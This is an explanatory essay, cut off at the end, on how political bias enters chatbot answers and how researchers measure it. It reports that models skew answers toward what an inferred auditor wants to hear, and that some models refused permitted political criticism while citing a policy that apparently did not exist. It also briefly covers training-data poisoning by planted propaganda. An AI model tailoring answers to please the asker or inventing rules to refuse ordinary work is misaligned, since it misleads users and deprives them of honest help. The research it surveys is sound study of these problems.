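# Bias in AI Answers from Training Data and from Developers' Filters, and Who Should Control It

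## How a chatbot's answer is made and where its makers intervene

AI is politically or culturally biased when the text or images it produces favor some views, groups or ways of life over others. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which compose text piece by piece from patterns in an enormous body of writing. People often attribute the bias to two sources. One is the training data, in which some views, groups and languages appear more often, or in a better light, than others. The other is what companies do deliberately when they train a model to answer in a certain way, attach instructions to it or block a topic. Those who make this argument usually conclude that users should be able to see and control these deliberate interventions.

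To call an answer biased, one has to compare it with a baseline, and people disagree about what the baseline should be. How an answer is made is easier to establish. Suppose a user types "Should abortion be legal?" Besides the user, two parties influence the reply. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company or agency that offers it in a product. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer-service bot on OpenAI's model is only an operator.

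### Choosing the text

Commercial developers publish little about their data. The most complete public record is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that released the data and code for every stage. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, whose developers may well use other settings, but its sequence of steps resembles that of other open projects.

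For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their rules removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. The language rule already matters for the abortion question, because the model can learn about the debates in Poland and Argentina only from English accounts of them.

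The team then used one program to assign each surviving page to one of 24 topics, including "Politics", and another to give it a quality score. The team trained the scoring program on positive examples from chat transcripts, sets of instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations from Reddit, with ordinary web text as the negative examples. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. A patient explanation of abortion law would presumably score well and a furious comment thread badly, whichever side each took.

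To decide how much of each topic to use, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture they predicted would do best on benchmark tasks. It leaned heavily toward science, mathematics and software, and the share of political text was a by-product. Within each topic, they then favoured high-scoring pages. In one illustrative setting, they drop the bottom 40 percent of pages and include the top 5 percent seven times. Each of these steps changes the text about abortion that the model is trained on, even though nobody in the process made a decision about abortion.

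Other data filters are blunter. The makers of the widely used C4 dataset removed any text containing even one term from a list of sexual vocabulary, whatever the context. As Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, such lists also suppress the work of sex educators, and they could remove a frank page of medical advice on abortion. Quality filters are less blunt, but those that take Wikipedia and similar pages as their model tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

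The developer makes most of these choices, though outsiders have some influence. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and propagandists can plant text for crawlers to collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that planted text, once captured by a crawl, has a 5.5 percent chance of passing a set of filters modelled largely on Olmo's. Any user can download Olmo's data and search it for "abortion", but nobody outside the company can do that with the data behind ChatGPT.

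### From base model to chat model

Pretraining turns the text into a base model. The program reads a passage, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. A base model is not yet an assistant, so given "Should abortion be legal?", it might continue with a poll result, three more essay questions, or the opening of a speech. The probability of each depends on how such passages usually continue in the data. The developer chooses the method, but no one at this stage writes down what the model should say about abortion.

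Even so, a base model reflects more than the web's text. Toward the end of base training, Ettinger and colleagues added 100 billion specially chosen tokens. About 6 percent of these were instructions paired with answers, meant to prepare the model for later training.

The next stage was post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model. Olmo was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where a question has no checkable answer, as with abortion, developers often take the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers human raters would prefer. Post-training took about 9 days of computing for Olmo's largest model, compared with about 47 for the base model. The chat model will tend to set out both sides of the abortion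 debate or give a verdict, depending on which the examples and scores favour.

Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that no developer can make a useful assistant without this stage, or carry it out without value judgments. They made the argument in a filing opposing a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to act against developers that suppress "accuracy" in AI systems. The claim served their case, but it is also a fair description of the engineering, since somebody has to decide which of two answers on abortion is better.

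Some developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, revised in December 2025 and August 2026) uses the example "Should euthanasia be legal?" The model should generally present context, such as laws, social norms and differing cultural views, and take no stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal, however, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong. Many opponents of abortion, and many defenders of a right to it, see abortion as a question of fundamental human rights, so they regard treating it as an open question, like euthanasia, as a concession to the other side. OpenAI acknowledges that its neutrality may be controversial for this reason. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude also asks for balanced information, neutral terms in place of loaded ones, and no unsolicited political opinions. On abortion, the terms themselves are disputed, such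 as "fetus" and "unborn child".

Users can read these documents but not the training examples, the instructions to the raters or the scores. A model also may not behave as the documents describe. OpenAI writes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company adds that the *Model Spec* is not a complete account of its training or of every internal policy.

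### When the question arrives

The remaining influences don't change the model itself but act each time someone uses it. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own fixed rules first, then its system messages, then operators' instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Guidelines, mostly on matters such as style, rank last, and context is enough to override them.

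An operator or a user may change the default neutral stance on moral questions by explicit instruction. A church or a group that campaigns for abortion rights could so build a chatbot on OpenAI's model that argues its own side. Anthropic also lets operators change Claude's political defaults, within limits. Users typically see neither the system messages nor the operator's. If the operator marks its instructions confidential, OpenAI wants the model to refuse to confirm or deny what they contain, but almost never to lie about them.

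OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It encourages outside operators to follow similar principles but does not require them to. Users can still learn of changes to ChatGPT's prompt only after they are made. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rewrote the prompt that sets ChatGPT's default personality to make it more conversational. The notice described the intended effect but did not include the new wording. It also reminded users that they could choose a different tone in the settings.

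Many chatbots also search the web and give the model the pages they find, so whoever sets the search rules can shape an answer without changing the model. In August 2025 Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, introduced a search tool built on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. Axios reported in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) that users might get results from only a narrow set of outlets, most of them supportive of Trump. An answer about abortion based on those outlets would differ from one based on medical journals, even if the model were the same. Users can often check the links under an answer, but it is harder for them to notice a rule that excluded other pages. OpenAI tells its models to ignore, by default, commands hidden in retrieved text, which protects against hijacking but not against a one-sided selection of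 sources.

A product with stored memory may keep notes from earlier conversations, or custom instructions that the user wrote, and feed them to the model along with the new question. If the notes record that the user is a midwife, the reply to a question about abortion may become more clinical. The developer designs the feature and the user supplies the content, knowingly for custom instructions and perhaps less so for notes. OpenAI's rules allow a user's history to change the style of an answer implicitly, but OpenAI wants an explicit request before the answer takes a different factual stance, so that the change does not happen unnoticed.

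Blocking filters come last. These are separate programs that check the question, the draft answer or both and stop whatever they classify as unsafe. Each filter's maker sets its categories. Stranisci and colleagues compared three filters and found that Meta had derived the fourteen categories of its Llama Guard from its own usage policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard includes a category for politically sensitive topics. The developer or operator decides whether to switch a filter on. A user who sees a refusal may not know whether a filter produced it, because the model's training can also lead it to refuse.

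Outside testers have the same difficulty. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to criticise governments, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off. The models still refused some requests, more often when the target was a repressive government, and the Board could not tell whether the data, the training or a deliberate restriction was responsible. Asking a model why it refused does not solve the problem. Some models refused to write a flyer, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, and then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. As far as the Board could tell, the policy did not exist.

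Governments intervene indirectly, by influencing the choices of developers and operators. They do this through local law, requests and pressure, and also as customers. The US, for example, has rules on which models federal agencies may buy. Users can see little of this influence in an answer, and the Oversight Board wants companies to notify them whenever a law or government request has shaped one.

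### Three meanings of "filter"

Arguments about bias often use "filter" for several of these steps at once. The word can mean any intervention, which is any step a developer or operator takes to change what a model would otherwise say, from post-training to the system prompt. It can also mean only the blocking filter. People who demand a chatbot "without filters" need to say which they mean, because a chatbot still works without a blocking filter, but removing every intervention leaves a base model, which may answer the question about abortion with more questions.

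Data filters are a third case, and they work differently from blocking filters. Stranisci and colleagues tested both kinds on the same web sentences. All four data filters let through a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover for bringing in voters, but all three blocking filters marked it unsafe. A model could therefore learn from a sentence that its product's blocking filter would later stop.

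Data filters also make it harder to separate bias in the training data from bias introduced by developers. Developers choose the filtering rules, and those rules determine how often a view appears in the text that the model learns from. If a model gives medical arguments about abortion more readily than religious ones because pages of medical explanation earned higher quality scores, a critic could correctly blame either the training data or the developer. The raw crawl would not be a neutral starting point, because it has proportions of its own. For example, two thirds of the pages that survived Olmo's first set of rules were exact copies of other pages. The selection may make little political difference. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that filtering and curation had only a limited effect on the overall political content of the datasets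 it compares.

### The argument in premises

The case for user control can now be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A chatbot's answers reflect what its training data represents.
2. They also reflect interventions that express political or cultural views.
3. Users can neither see nor change those interventions.
4. People affected by such choices should be able to see them and, within limits, change them.

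Therefore developers and operators should disclose their interventions and put them under users' control.

The word "reflect" is the problem in premise 1. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports an average correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of models, but a correlation doesn't show how much of the lean the data causes. Premise 2 needs a way to identify the interventions that express a view, because teaching a model to stop at the end of an answer is as much an intervention as teaching it to withhold a verdict on abortion. Premise 3 is too sweeping for products whose developers publish their rules and let users override some of them, although a published rule is only evidence of what the developer intended. Premise 4 covers the people affected, who are a larger group than users. A user who sets a chatbot to argue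 one side of the abortion question may pass its answers on to people who had no say in the setting.

The conclusion also combines two remedies, disclosure and user control, though a developer could adopt either without the other. It could publish every instruction it gives a model without letting anyone change them, or it could offer users settings and disclose nothing about what those settings don't control.

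## What counts as bias, and how it is measured

Removing bias from a chatbot requires some idea of what an unbiased answer would look like. People measure answers against at least four baselines, and they often switch between them in the middle of an argument. An invented example helps to distinguish them.

### Four baselines

Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers for entering its centre. Of the passages in a model's training data that take a side, 70 percent favour the charge. The city's residents are evenly split. When testers repeatedly ask the model whether the city should introduce the charge, 60 percent of its answers favour it.

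The model is biased against the charge when measured against the distribution of views in its training data, because it repeats the favourable view less often than its sources do. Few people would defend this baseline as a standard for good answers, since it lets whoever writes the most set the standard. It is more useful for tracing causes, because a gap between the data and the answers suggests that something besides the proportions of the data affected the answers.

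Measured against the distribution of views in a population, the same model is biased toward the charge by 10 points. Someone has to choose that population, and residents, suburban commuters and the product's users worldwide may all split differently. Opinion can also shift between when a developer trains the model and when someone asks it a question.

If the baseline is the factual evidence, the three percentages are irrelevant. If good studies showed that such charges cut traffic, a model that often denied this would be biased against the charge, however closely its verdicts matched the residents' opinions. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal on "accuracy" uses this baseline. But no study can settle whether lighter traffic is worth the cost to a nurse who drives in for the night shift, so the evidence can only partly answer the testers' question.

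The remaining baseline is equal treatment of opposing sides. A tester would ask the model for a speech in favour of the charge and a speech against it, and compare the two. The 60 percent figure doesn't predict the result of this test, because a model could write equally strong speeches for both sides and still favour the charge when someone demands a verdict. OpenAI's stricter default is that the model should give no verdict on contested moral questions. If the charge counts as such a question, the model breaks that rule every time it picks a side, even if its verdicts split exactly 50 to 50.

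Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, combines equal treatment with a survey. Stray would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach equally. In the city example, an answer that 55 percent of both supporters and opponents accept would beat one that 80 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents accept, regardless of the size of each camp. Somebody would still have to decide which positions are big or consequential enough to count as sides, and the best available answer may please few people. Stray suggests that perhaps only 20 percent of each side would approve of the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

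### The model that nobody altered

Every model reflects its developer's choices, and even a base model such as Olmo's depends on which text its makers chose. Many complaints about bias nevertheless assume a further baseline, the answer the model would have given if its developer had left it alone. A critic who says that a developer pushed a chatbot away from neutrality therefore can't produce the neutral version for comparison.

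Without a neutral model, the critic can still identify particular departures by comparing a model with and without one instruction, or before and after one stage of training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With the instructions, Claude's rhetoric about the two sides became more similar, and its answers became less helpful to about the same degree.

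A comparison like this shows the size and direction of a change, but not whether the starting point was right. If the base model sided with the city's charge 70 percent of the time and the chat model 60 percent, post-training would have moved the model 10 points against the charge. Measured against the residents' opinions, it would also have halved the model's lean.

Comparing a chat model with its base model is also hard. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, found that base models scored near the centre on political quizzes but leaned mildly left on three other tests. Rozado suspects that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, which would pull their average score toward the middle. If so, part of the apparent shift from a centrist base model to a left-leaning chat model would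 be an artefact of the quiz.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that a model has no neutral position to depart from. The centre is also a political position, saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality favours tolerance and civility. They add that, because a model's output is partly random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a one-sided answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that if neutrality has no clear definition, "political bias" can't have one either.

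These arguments show that no answer is neutral by every standard, but some answers are still more partial than others. If a chatbot writes a full speech for the city's charge and three bullet points against it, it has treated the two sides unequally, whatever one thinks of the political centre. Fisher and colleagues accept this, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate neutrality.

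Four of the eight approaches apply to a single answer. The model can refuse, offer related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or answer and label its own slant. Three apply to a whole system, which can give every user the same answer, match its leanings to each user's, or come with a published description of its overall bias. The last is a market with many models that lean in different directions.

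All of them have drawbacks. A refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased even if each refusal looks cautious. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak claim may seem more credible when it appears beside a strong one. Some of the eight are also incompatible. A chatbot can't both give everyone the same answer and adapt its politics to the user, so a developer's promise of "neutrality" means very little unless the developer specifies which kind.

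Fisher and colleagues also question whether people should want neutrality on every topic. Neutrality respects users' freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. But reliable information may not be spread evenly across political viewpoints, so a model that always balances its answers may have to draw on worse sources for one side.

### Separating preference from evidence

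That last problem affects any test that counts how often a model favours the left or the right, because the model may favour a side when the evidence does. David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for research on the accuracy of political forecasts, propose a remedy in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page on the funding site Manifund. They want to measure a model's *viewpoint preference* separately from its *epistemic integrity*. Viewpoint preference is the model's tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity is how well the model handles evidence, which includes recalling facts, testing claims impartially, stating each side's arguments accurately and making well-calibrated forecasts.

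They then define ideological bias as

bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity).

With a preference of 0.5 and an integrity of 0.8, the bias is 0.1. If integrity falls to 0.2, the same preference gives a bias of 0.4. The formula is based on the idea that a preference is suspect to the extent that the model is careless with evidence.

The formula works better for some questions than for others. It gives a bias score of zero whenever integrity is perfect, however strong the model's preference. That makes sense when the question is whether a charge reduces traffic. But on whether abortion should be legal, a model could have every fact right, still press one side's values on the user, and score zero. A model with no preference also scores zero, even if it always takes a middle position without looking at the evidence.

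Rozado's 2026 experiments rely more on *turnabout tests* than on the formula. In these tests, the evidence stays the same and only the political cue changes. In one group of tests, thirty models judged mathematical proofs, computer code, CVs and other largely nonpolitical material while the testers varied the politics of the person behind it. On average, the models slightly favoured left-leaning people, and more capable models did so less. In the other group, the models assessed research designs, news articles, policy outcomes and similar evidence in a political setting. The tilt to the left was larger in this group, and more capable models showed no comparable reduction.

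Telling the models to be centrist, to be rigorous or to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the tilt but didn't remove it. The objection that the left might have had better evidence doesn't apply to these results, at least where the testers matched the cases well. The results don't yet show whether models are worse than people at the same tasks, which Rozado plans to test next.

### Questionnaires and forced choices

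Most of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from political questionnaires. A researcher gives the model a series of statements and scores its replies. The statements may come, for example, from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Many questionnaires are forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick a listed answer and can't qualify it.

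Researchers can count the model's choices over many runs, or read the probability it gives each option. They sometimes express the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. In the city, the model's 60 to 40 preference for the charge is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the 70 to 30 split in its data is about 0.85. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of +1 means a preference of about 2.7 to 1.

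Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, and when the items come from opinion polls, researchers can compare a model with people who answered the same questions. But few users ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each quiz also defines the political centre in its own way.

Another weakness is that the answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three questionnaires, including 1,540 items from the Pew Research Center's polls. All six leaned left on all three. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 Pew items that most divide the parties. The researchers then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell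 to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. When the asker was instead a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models infer that the usual tester wants left-leaning answers, and partly adjust their answers to match. The researchers asked the models what a person wanted to hear when the question gave no sign of who was asking, and the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the models to describe that person, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

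The experiment clearly shows that a questionnaire score is not a fixed property of a model. The researchers' explanation for the baseline lean is less secure. They note that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right, but this rests on only six models, and the shift is itself calculated from the starting score. The added sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could treat it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would.

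### Open-ended answers

The alternative is to let the model write freely and then judge the text. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and scored them in three ways. He counted two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants". He also had a second AI model classify each policy recommendation as left, centrist or right, and rate the tone of the comments on 290 public figures. The chat models leaned left on every measure. Rozado notes that the phrase count may overstate the lean, because some of the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English.

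Researchers can also measure bias by asking people to judge models' answers. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini as the most neutral. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived, especially among Republicans. This method measures perceived slant, and readers can see an accurate statement about a disputed subject as partisan.

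The Washington Post took the questions for the most widely discussed test of 2026 from this study. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind several chatbots and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check that the results were stable, the Post asked every question five times and had an AI model classify those answers. These classifications matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases.

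OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent. Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

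The Post's scoring mixes baselines. It mainly checks for equal treatment, since an answer passes by including both sides. But Schaul also compares answers with public opinion, noting that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty although most Americans have long supported it. Only Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The other models offered no argument for conquest, but it is far from obvious that this made them more biased.

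Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. The objection about length is reasonable, because a model limited to 30 words can state a conclusion or name two sides, but it can hardly do both and give reasons.

A later rerun of the test measured the effect on GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that the Post had used. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent, and without any of the Post's instructions it fell to 34 percent. It fell further, to about 16 percent, when the test included only questions on which at least 30 percent of each party took the side assigned to it. With the same steps, the share for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 38 percent to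 zero.

When the rerun also scored framing, the weight given to evidence and the final recommendation, about two thirds of GPT-5.5's answers in the last and fairest condition were still at least somewhat left of centre, most of them moderately so. AI models did this scoring, though a person checked samples of their work on whether answers gave one side or both. The Post's 80 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gives one-sided answers in ordinary use, but it does show which side the model tends to leave out when there is no room for both.

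### Mirrored prompts and the developers' own tests

Testers can measure equal treatment directly with mirrored prompts, making the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's health policy, and comparing the answers. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly deep, engaged and well supported.

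Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 followed with 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 with 66. The test conditions differed slightly, because Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

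Because Anthropic used its own model to grade its models, it also checked the grades against GPT-5's. The two graders agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. High agreement means that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on much the same text may overlook the same things. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders sometimes differed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

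A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different kind of test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In another, the user says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't there. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded each answer from 0 (ideal) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

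The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially liberal ones. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and even its own reference answers scored above zero.

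The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes, homework and code, so it is a poor guide to how often answers about politics are biased. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. The test also left out answers that draw on web search.

### One model on several instruments

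Phan and colleagues tested newer models on Anthropic's pairs and added two measures. *Sentiment consistency* compares a model's rhetoric about 50 pairs of counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge reads both answers together and looks for techniques such as adding caveats for only one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam but wrote a long one on Christianity. *Helpfulness consistency*, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the answers, so a model that hedges equally with everyone scores badly.

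| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The low figures in the middle column depend on a strict judge, GPT-5.5 itself, though the models kept their relative order when other models did the judging. The figures also depend on the pairs being true counterparts. Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate accounts of them need not contain equal praise. Rozado and Tetlock held the evidence fixed because of this problem.

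Even so, GPT-5.5 looks heavily partisan in the Post's test, where 80 percent of its answers gave only the left's case, and balanced on Anthropic's pairs, where it scored 90 percent. These results are compatible because the Post asked the model for its own short answer to a political question, while Anthropic mostly asked it to do a task for one side and then for the other. A model can lean left when it has to choose and still help a conservative student with a debate speech as readily as a liberal one. Judging by the sentiment score, the two speeches may still differ in tone and caveats, which neither student would notice without seeing the other's speech.

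## What the training data contributes

Chatbots from competing companies lean the same way on most of these tests, which suggests a shared cause. One candidate is the public web, which they all learn from. If the text on the web leans one way, a program trained to predict it should lean that way too.

### From frequencies to answers

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. Suppose the words "The congestion charge is a" occur many times in the city model's data, followed by "success" in 70 percent of cases and by "failure" in the other 30. If the model gives "success" a probability of q, its average penalty is

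−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. It would be 0.69 for a model with q at 0.5 and 0.76 for an overconfident one with q at 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, whether the majority is right or just writes more.

The model learns these frequencies in context, though. In the data, "failure" might follow "As a shopkeeper in the centre, I think the charge is a" 80 percent of the time, and the model would learn that too. The 70 percent is an average over many contexts, whereas a user's question, with its tone and language, supplies only one.

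Chatbots commonly turn probabilities into words by drawing the next token at random, with a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T at 1, the split stays at 70 to 30. With T at 0.5, the program squares both numbers and picks "success" 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent, of the time. In log-odds, the lean doubles from 0.85 to 1.69. If the program always takes the most likely token, it picks "success" every time, and would do so even if the data were split 51 to 49.

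An operator who lowers the temperature to get steadier answers can therefore turn a majority in the data into near-unanimity in the answers, without having any view on the charge. The calculation is exact only when a single word determines which side an answer takes. A long answer requires sampling hundreds of words, and post-training has already changed the probabilities before sampling begins.

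### The politics of an open dataset

Outsiders can check real training data for such a majority only when the developer publishes the data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and three colleagues, began as a study of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The team randomly sampled English documents from both stages of base training and from the example answers for post-training, and took every English document from the set of better and worse answers.

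Another language model, Llama 3.3, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with all non-political documents counted as neutral. When the team compared its labels with those people had given to news articles, Llama scored 71 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. It scored 82 percent on 200 documents from the training data.

| OLMo 2 data | Documents examined | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning document |
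|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main base training | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late base training | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Better and worse answers | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Most of the text had no detectable political lean, but the text that did usually leaned left. In the base-training data, blogs made up a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones, while the reverse was true of established news outlets.

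A later version of the paper covers the data behind Olmo 3 and two other open models, Falcon and Pythia. The imbalance in this base training data is smaller, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. To check the direction without a classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, and again found more from the left. The ratio doesn't measure error, however. The left-leaning documents often called for urgent action on scientific grounds, so some may have been labeled left-leaning partly because of the evidence they report.

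The team then compared the data with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection. The correlation was 0.90 for OLMo 2, close to the average of 0.88 in the later version.

This correlation is high, but it doesn't measure how far the model leans compared with its data. If the documents' support for three policies were 10, 20 and 30 points above neutral, and the model's were 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model leaned three to five times as far as its data. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. For the Olmo 3 base model and its main dataset, the estimate is 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.99. Pythia's is 0.66, and its interval includes zero because the model gave many invalid answers.

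Another problem is that the stances in different datasets have an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's views would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The models could also match the data for some other reason. For example, if the people who rate answers during post-training share the outlook of the people who write on the web, the models would match the web text even if it had little effect on them. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative rather than causal, and say that they don't establish that altering the data would shift a model in proportion.

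### Training on partisan text

Testing whether the data causes the lean requires changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected six bodies of text of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites and from Reddit. After removing posts that a classifier marked as potentially hateful, they continued each model's training on one body of text at a time. They then scored the results on the Political Compass Test, where each axis runs from −10 to 10.

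The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. When the team tried to produce an extreme model with more partisan text and more passes over it, the scores stayed well short of either end of the scale.

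The partisan text also affected models that only classify text. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false news. The versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising hate against Black people, scoring about 90 percent compared with 88 or 89 for the right-leaning versions. They were also stricter about false claims from right-leaning outlets than about those from outlets such as CNN, while the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern. A website that used one of these models to moderate posts could therefore treat the two political sides unequally.

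The experiment shows that text can cause a lean, but it is a poor guide to how much of a chatbot's lean comes from its data. Each partisan version trained on concentrated text from one side at the end of its training. In ordinary pretraining, text from both sides is mixed together among trillions of tokens about everything else. The models were also tiny by current standards, and neither was a chatbot.

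### Text written by governments

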